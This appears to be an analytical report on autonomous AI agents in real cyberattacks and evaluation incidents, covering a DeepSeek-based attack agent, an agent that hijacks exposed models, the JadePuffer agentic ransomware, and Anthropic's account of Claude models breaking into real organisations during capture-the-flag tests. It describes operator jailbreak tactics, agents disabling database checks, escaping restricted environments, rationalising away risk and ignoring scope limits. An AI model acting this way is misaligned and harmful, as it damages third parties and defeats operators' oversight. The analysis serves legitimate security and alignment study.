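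This went against the operator's wishes far more clearly than anything in the 7 May session. It was also easy to foresee, since almost anyone would know that a hacker wants to keep his keys private. As with plan C in the example of the three extortion plans, the vagueness of the order does little to excuse an outcome this bad.

But an agent can miss an obvious danger rather than knowingly ignore it. A simple file server of this type shares whatever folder it starts in, so the agent may have just run the command from the folder it was already in, without considering which files it would publish. This would be a mistake, and partly the operator's fault if his command did not name a folder.

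A divergent aim fits the facts less well. An agent that wanted to expose a criminal might have sent the files to someone, or at least deliberately slowed the attacks, and Unit 42 reports neither. The exposure also did not help the agent with its task, so the agent was not sacrificing its operator's interests to reach the goal he had set.

Outsiders rarely see complete logs of criminal agents, and they saw these because the setup was careless. Operators who lock down their agents' environments leave less evidence, and their agents may behave differently, so this case may not generalise to them.

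### An agent that runs on other people's models

Choosing new victims is normal for an agent built to find them. An agent that seized computing power for itself without orders would be more serious, because the instrumental convergence thesis predicts that agents will seek more resources. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec described an attack agent that at first looks like an example, because it runs on AI models belonging to strangers.

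Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that Symantec found the agent through a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. That summer the agent's operators mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt. The prompt told the model to scan for targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. A directive the operators called "Skynet" mode told it to keep finding and infecting new machines.

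The operators designed the tool to take over other people's models. The clearest evidence is that the first takeover happens before the agent can decide anything about the attack. A model can make those decisions only after it receives the prompt, and by then the operators are already using it without its owner's consent.

The operators also had their own good reasons to want it. According to Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, the victim pays for the computing, the attackers stay anonymous, and they avoid the bans that a model's provider would impose for abuse. Poireault also says the agent searches for more exposed models. A hijacked model might therefore help find the next one, but it would be doing so for a tool that the operators had built for that purpose.

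The prompt left the choice of victims open but was quite specific about what to do to them. It came with about 74 tools, many more than its own summary mentioned, including some for controlling a botnet (a network of infected computers), so a model had plenty of room to choose means the operators had not thought of. Symantec did not see any model do this, because the decoy never carried out the instructions. A Russian account, *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* ("One order, 100 thousand actions"; Antipov, 2026), adds that nobody has confirmed a successful attack on a real target. The captured history showed that the agent had tried three times to find weaknesses in a legal training platform and had found nothing it could use. Symantec's discovery is therefore good evidence of what the operators wanted, but it provides almost no evidence of what an agent would choose.

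The prompt shows that the operators expected the model to resist. They told it that reading passwords and keys was ordinary programming work, cast it as a fictional companion devoted to the operator, and treated any refusal as betrayal. According to Markovic, they also banned words such as "illegal" and "ethical" from its coding replies. They would not have needed these instructions if they had expected the model to choose these crimes by itself.

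Humans also made the decision in similar cases. In June 2026, Sysdig, another security company, observed an attacker using exposed models as the "brain" of an automated hacking tool. Unit 42 investigated a separate intrusion in which the attacker used stolen cloud keys to take over a company's AI services and run later stages of the attack on them. Specialised agents did much of the work, but Unit 42 attributes the objectives and consequential decisions to the human.

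In March 2026 somebody sent an exposed model server the full instructions of Strix, a well-known security-testing agent, and aimed it at a third party's live website. According to Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent*, the 140,000-character instructions required the agent to work for at least 2,000 steps and never ask for permission. Such a minimum can itself cause harm that nobody asked for, because an agent that runs out of useful things to do after 300 steps may fill the other 1,700 by probing systems its operator had no interest in.

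## JadePuffer, ransomware that left nothing to sell back

The DeepSeek agent did not break into any machines in the session Unit 42 recovered, so its poor choices did not harm its targets. Seven weeks later, in late June 2026, another agent encrypted the configuration records on an unnamed organisation's production server, deleted the originals, left a ransom demand and then began deleting whole databases. Clark (2026) published the security company Sysdig's account, *JADEPUFFER*, on 1 July and called the attack the first documented case of agentic ransomware, meaning extortion that a language model drives from start to finish. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the operator, although many later reports use it for the agent.

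The agent got in through a machine running Langflow, the DeepSeek agent's first target. It searched that machine for passwords and keys, then used it to attack its real target, a separate server exposed to the internet. That server ran a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba service that stores other programs' settings. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password, but Sysdig doesn't know where the password came from.

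Once inside, the agent generated a random key, made an encrypted copy of the configuration records and deleted the originals and their history. It added a database table containing a ransom message, a Bitcoin address and an email address. Two minutes later it inserted a new message that gave the number of encrypted records as 1,342.

The agent also wrote a list of "High-ROI databases to drop", where ROI means return on investment and dropping a database means deleting it. The list included customer and user databases, with a comment that a particular server already held a copy of the data. When one deletion failed because other data depended on that database, the agent switched off the check that had blocked it and tried again. It chose another database to delete because that one was the largest.

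### What was missing between the attack and the money

Clark found problems with the key, the payment address and the backup. The agent's script displayed the key once, without saving it to a file or sending it to another machine. The Bitcoin address matched a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation. The address of the supposed backup server appeared only in the agent's comment, and Sysdig found no evidence that anyone had copied data there. The backup matters most for the deleted databases, which no key could restore because the agent's published scripts encrypted only the configuration records.

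Extortionists who lock or delete data make money by selling it back. On Sysdig's evidence, the agent carried out the visible parts of the crime but left out what the operator needed to profit from it. This makes JadePuffer the closest criminal case to a harmful proxy, with encrypted records and a threatening note in place of a paid ransom. The DeepSeek agent only wasted time on its proxies, installation counts and GitHub stars, whereas JadePuffer's agent may have destroyed an organisation's data without benefiting even the criminal.

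But the operator might still have been paid. A victim can't see that the attacker has lost the key, and might pay anyway. A wrong Bitcoin address is worse for the operator, because the money goes to a stranger. However, the ransom message that Clark reproduces doesn't name a sum, so a victim would have had to write to the email address to learn the price. The operator could then have supplied a different Bitcoin address.

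### Where the printed key went

Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. This would be true if the key disappeared as soon as the script displayed it, but an agent's scripts usually display things for the agent to read, and this agent clearly read a lot of their output. When a storage service replied in an unexpected format, the agent's next script handled that format. Clark also reports that the contents of a stolen password file appeared word for word in the attacker's terminal. The agent probably got the figure of 1,342 records the same way.

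The key therefore probably reached the agent's session too. Programs that run agents often keep session logs, as the DeepSeek operator's program did, so JadePuffer's operator might have been able to recover the key just by searching a log. The key could still have been lost if the program kept no log, or if the operator deleted the log without knowing what it contained.

Some evidence suggests that the displayed key never reached the operator. Clark mentions text "planted" on the Langflow machine and a stolen file landing "inside the jail", so this machine was probably a decoy that Sysdig was watching. The agent ran its scripts through that machine, so if the key had come back the same way, Sysdig might have captured it and been able to help the victim. Yet Clark describes the records as unrecoverable. Clark does not explain whether Sysdig captured this script's output or only the script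 itself. "Never stored or sent" is a fair description of the code, but it doesn't establish that the operator had no key.

### A failure with no error message

The simplest explanation is that the agent made a mistake. It was good at fixing failures it could see. When it created an administrator account on Nacos and could not log in, it worked out a likely cause, rebuilt the account and issued the fix 31 seconds after the failed login. But throwing away the encryption key caused no error for the agent to react to, and the script ended by displaying a message that the ransom note was in place.

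dyb (2026), in *The verification bottleneck is one bottleneck w two victims*, compares this to ordinary software written by agents, which can pass every test and still have a fault that nobody tested for. The writer, a pseudonymous blogger, argues that the attack worked and the extortion failed because the operator did not check the agent's output. This is a plausible account of the key. The agent certainly knew how to save things, since it had earlier written stolen credentials to a file, so it more likely overlooked the need than lacked the skill.

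The comment about the backup is harder to interpret. The agent wrote it in its own code, where the victim was unlikely to read it, so it was probably not a bluff. It reads like a justification for deleting the databases, which suggests the agent recognised that destroying valuable data makes sense for an extortionist only if someone keeps a copy. The agent may have mistakenly believed that a copy existed. It would be more worrying if the agent had no grounds for believing this and went ahead anyway, because it would then have disregarded a condition it had just written down.

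The comment might also be true. Sysdig mostly saw what passed through the Langflow machine, while the database server was open to the internet. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* infers from the unexplained password that a person had obtained it through an earlier break-in. That person could have copied the databases before the agent started and told the agent so. Clark told CyberScoop that a human had set up "the staging server used for the stolen data". This goes further than his report, which treats the copying as the agent's unverified claim. If the copy existed, deleting the databases was a normal step in this kind of extortion.

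### A ransom note from the textbook

A language model can also make this sort of mistake by reproducing a familiar pattern without checking that it works. The Bitcoin address is the best evidence for this. Bitcoin addresses include a check against typing errors, so an address that a model made up would almost certainly be invalid. A model that supplied a valid address from memory must have seen it somewhere, and the example from the documentation appears in a lot of text about Bitcoin.

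The printed key fits the same explanation. A demonstration script only needs to display the key, because the person running it is looking at the screen. The ransom message also contains stock claims that the code does not support. The agent wrote that it had encrypted customer data and personal information, but the script encrypted only the configuration records. The message also named a stronger form of encryption than MySQL uses by default.

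If this is right, it weakens the comparison with an agent that searches for the best plan and finds a destructive one. An agent that reproduces the outline of a ransomware attack may not have compared it with any other plan. But copying can't explain everything the agent did, because it ranked this victim's databases by value and size and adapted its methods to this server. According to Clark, the name of its ransom table also matches no known family of MySQL attacks, and the email address wasn't in any threat database Sysdig checked.

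The operator could have made the same mistake by copying a sample address into the agent's instructions or leaving a placeholder there, and the ransom note would have been identical. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, blames an unskilled operator who let the agent encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the keys. Walton treats the Bitcoin address as not belonging to the operator, which Sysdig did not establish. But his criticism about the keys holds no matter who wrote the script, because an operator who cared about decryption could have tested it before the attack.

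### Operators who never meant to restore anything

Human criminals were deleting data and charging for its return long before agents could. In January 2017, attackers emptied tens of thousands of MongoDB databases that their owners had left open to the internet, and left notes offering to return the data for Bitcoin. In many cases the attackers had not copied the data, and some victims paid and got nothing. Similar attacks on MySQL servers followed a month later. These attacks took few resources, since a short script can delete a database in seconds, while copying one takes time and storage.

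Earlier malware has also used encryption that nobody could reverse. In June 2017 NotPetya, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, locked computers around the world and demanded $300 in Bitcoin from each victim. The code that victims were supposed to send with their payment was a string of random characters, so the attackers could not have used it to work out a key. Many researchers concluded that the malware's purpose was destruction and that the ransom demand was a disguise.

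JadePuffer's operator may have had similar intentions. If so, the operator lost nothing when the key went missing, and had approved or even ordered the agent's choices. Sabotage seems less likely than fraud, since CyberScoop describes JadePuffer as financially motivated. But fraud alone explains only the key and the backup, not the Bitcoin address, because a fraudster who doesn't intend to return the data still wants to receive the money.

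The address would make sense if the operator controlled it. Clark found that it belongs to a live wallet, which had received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions. Its owner had moved every deposit out immediately, leaving a balance of zero. Such a wallet could belong to a criminal collecting payments, or to somebody who controls a famous example address and collects whatever people send there by accident. Clark gives both possibilities, and in ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* described them as a coincidence or a hallucination.

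Two people do not end up with the same Bitcoin address by chance, so if the address is the operator's own, the operator must be someone who controls this well-known example. That is possible, but it is much more likely that a model or a careless human copied the example. New deposits would not settle the matter, because the public Bitcoin ledger shows whether money arrived after the attack but not who owns the wallet.

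If the operator did control the wallet and never planned to restore anything, the attack was a working fraud, and the agent did nothing its operator would regret. Sysdig's evidence does not rule this out, but a mistake is more likely, mainly because the operator probably did not control the wallet.

### The prompt that Sysdig never saw

Clark writes that Sysdig could not see the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work) or its configuration. This limits every explanation above, because the same scripts could have come from very different instructions. If the operator wrote "make money from this server", the agent chose to encrypt the records and delete the databases. But the operator may have written "encrypt the records, delete the databases and leave a note with this address", in which case the agent carried out someone else's bad plan.

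Clark told CyberScoop that a person set up and aimed the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim. The agent therefore did not choose which organisation to attack, something the DeepSeek agent had tried to do. Its comments about value and size suggest that it chose what to destroy once it was there, although an operator could have told it to go after the most valuable databases first.

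Sysdig's claim that the model drove the attack from end to end has drawn some criticism. In *JADEPUFFER*, written for the security company Securonix, Kumar (2026) graded the evidence in Sysdig's report using no other data. He was highly confident that the rapid, specific corrections pointed to an agent. He gave medium weight to the explanatory comments, which humans sometimes write too, and to signs that the attacker had understood text planted on the machine. He gave low weight to the Bitcoin address. Kumar concludes that an agent probably did much of the hands-on work, but he does not rule out that a human set up or supervised the operation.

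*Agentic Ransomware* (2026), from the security company Brandefense, points out that the case rests on a single vendor's report. Sysdig sells products for detecting attacks of this kind, and being first to document a new threat is good publicity. The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's late-August episode *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an interview with Clark and a colleague, introduced the attack more cautiously as "one of the first documented cases".

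The evidence of speed is good, but it mostly concerns repairs. Fast repairs don't show that a model also chose the tasks. *3AM Hits European Schools*, written by Baciu and published by the security company Bitdefender in November 2026, describes a later intrusion by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group. The attacker retried failed commands after 40 to 101 seconds, however much the commands had changed, but took minutes to move on to a new task. Baciu thinks this is the pattern one would see if a person chose each task and a model handled the retries. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine and could not rule out that somebody was copying text back and forth between a model and the victim's network.

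JadePuffer's agent was faster, with gaps of 11 to 19 seconds between the steps of its login repair, so it is less likely that a person was pasting in those commands by hand. But Clark gives no comparable timings for the move from exploring the server to encrypting records, or from encrypting records to deleting databases. Whether the agent chose the harm depends on who made those two decisions. Just before the encryption, the agent wrote a small marker file to show that it had finished cleaning up after itself. Clark reads this as the agent signalling that it was ready to proceed. The file may have been the agent's note to itself, but an agent working through an operator's list or waiting for approval could also have written it.

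The operator also had time to check the agent's work, because the campaign was not one uninterrupted run. Clark mentions that the agent reacted to planted text in sessions weeks apart. Nothing in the report suggests that the operator objected to the agent's actions, so there is no evidence of persistence. A mistake is the most likely of the four readings, though either the operator or the agent could have made it.

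### The program that arrived in July

JadePuffer returned to the same Langflow machine after Sysdig published its report. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on 20 July, describes a new program, ENCFORGE, that the agent tried to run there. ENCFORGE contained the same contact email as the June ransom note, which is the main reason Sysdig attributes it to the same operator. The reuse also makes it less likely that the model invented the email address in June. If the email address was real, the June victim could have contacted the operator despite the problem with the Bitcoin address.

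ENCFORGE handles keys as professional ransomware does. It encrypts files with a secret key, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Only someone with the matching private key can decrypt the secret key, so the operator can leave it in encrypted form on the victim's machine and still sell the means of recovery. The following differences from June affect payment.

| | June attack | July attack |
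|---|---|---|
| Key | Displayed once by a script | Locked so that the holder of a private key can recover it |
| Payment | Bitcoin address in the note, with an email contact | Email contact, with instructions to follow |
| Original data | Records and databases deleted | Files encrypted and renamed |
| Copy held by the attacker | Asserted by the agent, with no evidence | None seen, and the program cannot send data |

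Two other features suggest that somebody cared about recovery. ENCFORGE only scans for files unless the person or agent running it adds an explicit instruction to encrypt. It can also restart after an interruption without encrypting the same files twice, which could corrupt them. An operator who wanted only to destroy data would not need either feature.

Clark nevertheless calls the operator's approach "destruction-first" because Sysdig saw no data theft, no website for leaking data and no payment portal, so the operator's only leverage was the locked files. ENCFORGE also includes code for disabling Windows recovery tools, and it targets about 180 file types, including those that hold trained AI models. Clark estimates that rebuilding one such model could cost between $75,000 and $500,000. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, makes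 a stronger claim, since "wipe" suggests that nobody could recover the files.

These features are just as consistent with an operator who wants to sell the files back. Criminals who do restore data also disable their victims' backups, because a victim with a backup has no reason to pay. A model that costs half a million dollars to rebuild is worth holding for ransom, but only for someone with a working decryption key. "Destruction-first" reasonably describes the threat to a victim, but is a weaker description of what the operator wanted.

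The July program is weak evidence of what the operator intended in June, because Sysdig had by then published what was wrong with the first attack. The operator might have cared about decryption all along, or might have realised only from the report that future victims would now refuse to pay. Encrypting a key with a public key is also so common that a programmer or a model would probably include it without much thought. Sysdig has not seen the private key, and the operator may never have intended to use it.

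Knowing when ENCFORGE was built would help settle this. Clark believes that JadePuffer matured within days, which is possible with AI writing the code. But ENCFORGE is a compiled program with code for both Windows and Linux and a separate key generator, and the operator could have built or bought it earlier. If it existed before the June attack, the operator already had a reliable way to keep data recoverable, and the improvised script looks more like the agent's own choice. Otherwise, the July program is only modest evidence that the operator wanted recoverable data in June.

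The July attack may not have worked either. The agent asked the operator's server for a file called "lockd", but Sysdig found the program there under the name ".lockd", and the download failed. The agent then wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes to break out of its restricted environment and run ENCFORGE on the underlying machine. The final script copied the program from the folder where the download should have put it. Clark does not explain how the program would have got there, or report that any files were encrypted. Either way, the agent no longer had to decide how to keep the key, because the operator had moved that job into a fixed program.

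## Claude models that attacked real organisations during hacking exercises

Sysdig never saw the instructions that JadePuffer's operator wrote, and most of the other criminal cases have similar gaps. Security tests leave much more complete records. To measure how well a model can hack, a developer gives it a goal much like a criminal's, such as getting a secret from somebody else's machine by any method that works. The tester keeps the prompt, every command and the model's written reasoning, and can rerun the model from any point in the session to find out what would have changed its behaviour.

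In the summer of 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, covers four incidents. Anthropic was both the developer and the operator, and it didn't want the models to attack anyone outside the exercise, so it is easier to say what counts as misalignment here than in the cases with a criminal operator. The main difference from a crime is that the models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation. Criminals don't usually tell an agent that, though several of those described above told it that they had permission.

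### Four exercises that reached the internet

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises supplied by Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests. In these exercises, the agent must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, on a target machine. Each prompt described a fictional scenario and a target, and stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment gave it access. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, and worked for 10 to 34 hours without any human messages.

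| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not abort the task | Broke into an outsider's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private details | It used up its budget of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag on the fictional company's system | Attacked a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | In that run, it lost access |
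| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a plan that led outside the exercise | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | It recognised a real company and stopped |

In three of the four cases, the model looked for another route after the permitted one had failed, as in the office tasks where Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route.

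The exception is Mythos 5, which read a document inside the exercise indicating that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a particular package from PyPI, the public repository for Python software. No such package existed, so Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for it to be installed. Anthropic is not sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution. If they did, the exercise itself led towards a public repository, and the plan would have been harmless only if the exercise had really been simulated.

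Mythos 5 spent most of the session getting the account it needed to publish the package. The account required an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. So an agent whose task was to find a piece of text ended up trying payment credentials and searching for cryptocurrency. This fits the instrumental convergence thesis. Mythos 5 stopped looking for money once it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, so there is no sign that it sought money for any other purpose. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. All of them probably belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One system leaked its own access credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into the company's live database.

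Incidents this serious were rare. Anthropic found the first three, which involved six runs, when it reviewed 141,006 runs. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. But six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor estimate of how readily the models attack outsiders, because few of the other runs are likely to have had both internet access and a stalled task.

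### Two explanations from the same company

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the program that connects a model to its tools.) The prompts had said that there was no internet, so the models assumed, "arguably reasonably", that what they found online was part of the exercise. Anthropic thought that Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained the scope. This explanation combines two of the four readings of a means that nobody requested, a mistake about the facts and an unstated limit. It is also very close to the reply that one more sentence from the operator would have prevented the harm.

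A month later, Anthropic had changed its mind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed poor security, but also described two faults in the models, which the September assessment calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing. Recklessness means being willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but models do not write down everything that affects their choices.

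Part of the July account still held, as Anthropic again found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide anything and no coordination with other agents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) had drawn a similar conclusion about goals from the first disclosures. Anthropic also regards the incidents as worse cases of faults it had already seen in milder forms, such as when Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in a business test.

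*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, stresses that nobody had specifically authorised what the models did. This is true, but it does not show which of the two explanations is right, because the exercises prescribed no method and so nobody had specifically authorised the models' legitimate steps either.

The explanations predict different behaviour. If a model attacked outsiders because it honestly believed they were simulated, good evidence that they were real should have changed its mind and its behaviour. A reckless model would notice the evidence and carry on, perhaps with a new justification. Anthropic tested this mainly by resampling: rerunning a model from a point in a recorded session, often with the text edited, to see whether its behaviour changes. For reruns of several steps, another Claude model simulated the outside systems'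 responses.

Resampling measures what a model does and does not depend on the model's account of itself. But invented responses may look wrong to the model. Everything before the chosen point also stays in the record, including any harm the model had already done, so a model may continue an attack partly because it is already in the middle of one. Anthropic used language models to grade most of the results and could not check them all by hand, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

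### What Mythos 5 did with the evidence

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the session one at a time, without the context, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the session, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases (about 1%). It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the remaining 27%.

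This comparison makes Mythos 5 look somewhat worse than it should. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, while Mythos 5 was busy with something else. Unlike the fresh copies, Mythos 5 had also read a prompt that ruled out internet access, which gave it good reason to expect a simulation, so it should have needed more evidence to conclude otherwise.

But a strong expectation of being in a simulation is only a partial excuse. Suppose Mythos 5 began 99% sure that its surroundings were simulated, and that each real-looking output was only twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. If the outputs were independent, seven of them would multiply the odds by 128 and make the real internet more likely than a simulation. The session ran to nearly 1,900 actions and produced far more than seven such outputs. They were not independent, since a perfect replica of the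 internet would explain all of them. But an agent that took the possibility of a replica seriously should have tested it, and Mythos 5 never did so systematically.

Anthropic paused the session at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. Most of what it saw in between suggested that the internet was real, so its growing confidence that it was not is harder to excuse. The figure rose again to about 40% after the program had compressed the long session record for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated record had been reinforcing that belief. The wording of such questions affects the answers, so the trend is more reliable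 than the exact percentages.

Early on, Mythos 5 had also written, without being told, that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable real-world attack. It later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Since it had already ruled out attacking real targets, an operator would only have needed to tell it that these targets were real.

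Anthropic reran the exercise from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, adding technical signs that the systems were real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11% without the added signs, but it still went on with the attack in about 45%, the same share as before. Adding signs that the systems were fake made no clear difference to its actions either.

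An honest mistake could still explain some of this, because Mythos 5 may have thought it unlikely that a target was real even when it wrote that the target "may be real". When Anthropic asked at the end of these reruns whether real people or systems might be affected, Mythos 5 acknowledged this in 17% of its answers, compared with 10% without the added evidence, and the error bars overlap.

Recklessness does not require certainty, though. A tester who thinks there is a 5% chance that a booby-trapped package will reach strangers should not publish it for an exercise. Mythos 5 gave that estimate in one exchange. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. Across all the cases in which it had admitted some chance of harm, it retreated to complete certainty 56% of the time when asked this second question, and stopped or scaled back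 its actions only 7% of the time. When it lowered its estimate under questioning, it probably did so to justify continuing.

It is much less clear whether Mythos 5 knew it was doing this. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool produced text indicating that the environment was real. The tool's output is sometimes false, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

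When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the rate at which Mythos 5 pursued the original route fell to 0%. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. That is better than attacking, since it shows that Mythos 5 preferred to avoid real targets once it could not deny that they were real. But a model that keeps looking for something it can call simulated may well mislabel another real system.

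### A reminder that wore off

If vague instructions caused the attacks, stating the limit should prevent them. Anthropic tested this by inserting a scope reminder, a message telling the agent which systems it may touch, into the Mythos 5 session at points near the harmful actions. It then counted how often the model stopped.

| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
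| No reminder | 0% |
| Last thing before the model's next turn | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |

The first two rows strongly support the reply, because a short message took the same agent, in the middle of the same attack, from never stopping to nearly always stopping. The rest of the table is evidence against it, because Mythos 5 usually ignored the rule even though it was still in the record and only three turns old. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action because it has already been following it, and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents.

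The later rows probably exaggerate the problem. Mythos 5 wrote the turns between the reminder and the restart in the original session, which had no reminder. The edited record therefore shows it reading the rule and ignoring it for three turns. The rerun measures whether it corrects itself after that, so the 40% figure mostly applies to an agent that has already broken a rule. In a real session, it would have stopped immediately nine times out of ten.

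Some less artificial evidence comes from auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a separate classifier can deny an action and tell the agent why. The tests ran without it, but Anthropic applied it to the transcripts afterwards. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. In a small number of reruns that continued from a denial, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different way of doing something similar and was blocked again. Mythos 5 was persistent in these reruns, but its changes were simple and Anthropic did too few reruns to give a rate.

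In response, Anthropic's August rules for outside testers require every prompt to define the scope and to phrase limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment. The claim "You do not have internet access" doesn't prohibit anything, and an agent that finds it does have access can easily explain this by assuming the internet is simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies however the test is configured.

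### A real company with the right name

Opus 4.7's task was to learn the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found a working website belonging to a company with a nearly identical name. It noted in its reasoning that the site and its users were real, but attacked anyway because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

The assumption had some basis, since the name matched and the site was reachable from the exercise network. During the attack, Opus 4.7 also found accounts with names like "ctf", the usual abbreviation for capture the flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. Traces of earlier break-ins may therefore have made the site look more like a legitimate target to later agents.

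Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real, so more evidence of that should not have stopped it, but evidence about permission might have. Anthropic added one kind of evidence or the other to the session and measured how often the model acted against the real site.

| Text added to the session | Any action against the real site | Changing data, bypassing logins or scanning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
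| A registration record for a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner from the site stating that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 largely respected a notice from the target itself, and nearly all of its activity after the notice was reading pages and data. It completely obeyed a direct prohibition. On this evidence, the lack of a stated limit in the prompt explains much of the harm.

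It doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 failed to see the limit on its own. When asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had granted that permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had none. So it could work out the answer once somebody asked, but it raised questions of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. The stakes were also high, because the run that Anthropic studied most closely included deleting a user's account, which wasn't needed to learn a name. As in the example of plan C, a rough guess about what the operator would mind should have been enough.

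A criminal can easily use an agent that behaves this way, because its restraint depends on whether it thinks it has permission, and it rarely checks. A false claim of authorised testing may be all an attacker needs. The attacker in Mexico told Claude that the work was authorised, while Opus 4.7 invented the authorisation without being told of any.

### The model that stopped

The internal research model's behaviour at first looked encouraging in the July disclosure. After its target shut down, the model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided that it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system that it believed was another competitor's target. When it later saw a real company's name, it declared the company out of scope and stopped without being prompted. Anthropic said in July that its most recent model had behaved best, and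 that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately.

Resampling suggested that the model had backed off by luck. When Anthropic reran it from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It never did so when a fictional company's name replaced the real one, and always did when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real. The evidence of a real victim therefore affected the model's behaviour, but rarely led it to conclude on its own that the company was real.

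How bad 5.5% is depends on whether the model would stop later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would be more likely than not to stop within about 130 actions. If whatever kept it going at first also kept it going later, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The research model's tests of the internet were also biased, though less so than Mythos 5's reasoning. A fresh copy judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be real, while the model had labelled 31% of it that way at the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted the bias when questioned. It was less good at acting on its stated principles. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not take the next step if it knew the target was real, but in 210 of those 225 it then continued, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing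 what it would do.

Letting the model give up made far more difference. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty by using a command and giving a valid reason. In reruns that started when the model discovered its target was down, it quit within four turns every time. It quit within ten turns in 40% of reruns that started later, when it had been deliberating about whether the internet was real.

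In January, the early version of Opus 4.6 recognised that it had made its own task impossible and tried to abort, but another misconfiguration stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the session. Between attempts, it accessed an outsider's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise without checking whether it had permission. Anthropic found this incident late and did not resample it. It finds the case less worrying than the others, mainly because of the attempts to quit, which suggest that the model was not determined to complete the task by any means. The criminals' prompts described earlier deliberately trap agents in the same way, by requiring thousands of steps and forbidding them to ask a human.

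### The same prompts with other models

The vague prompt is probably not the whole explanation, because different models behaved differently from the same point in a session. Anthropic tested several models from the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of reruns, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 always held back. The ranking was different in the other sessions, and Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model turned on its neighbours. The tests covered only a single turn, and in most cases the model was continuing a session that another model had written.

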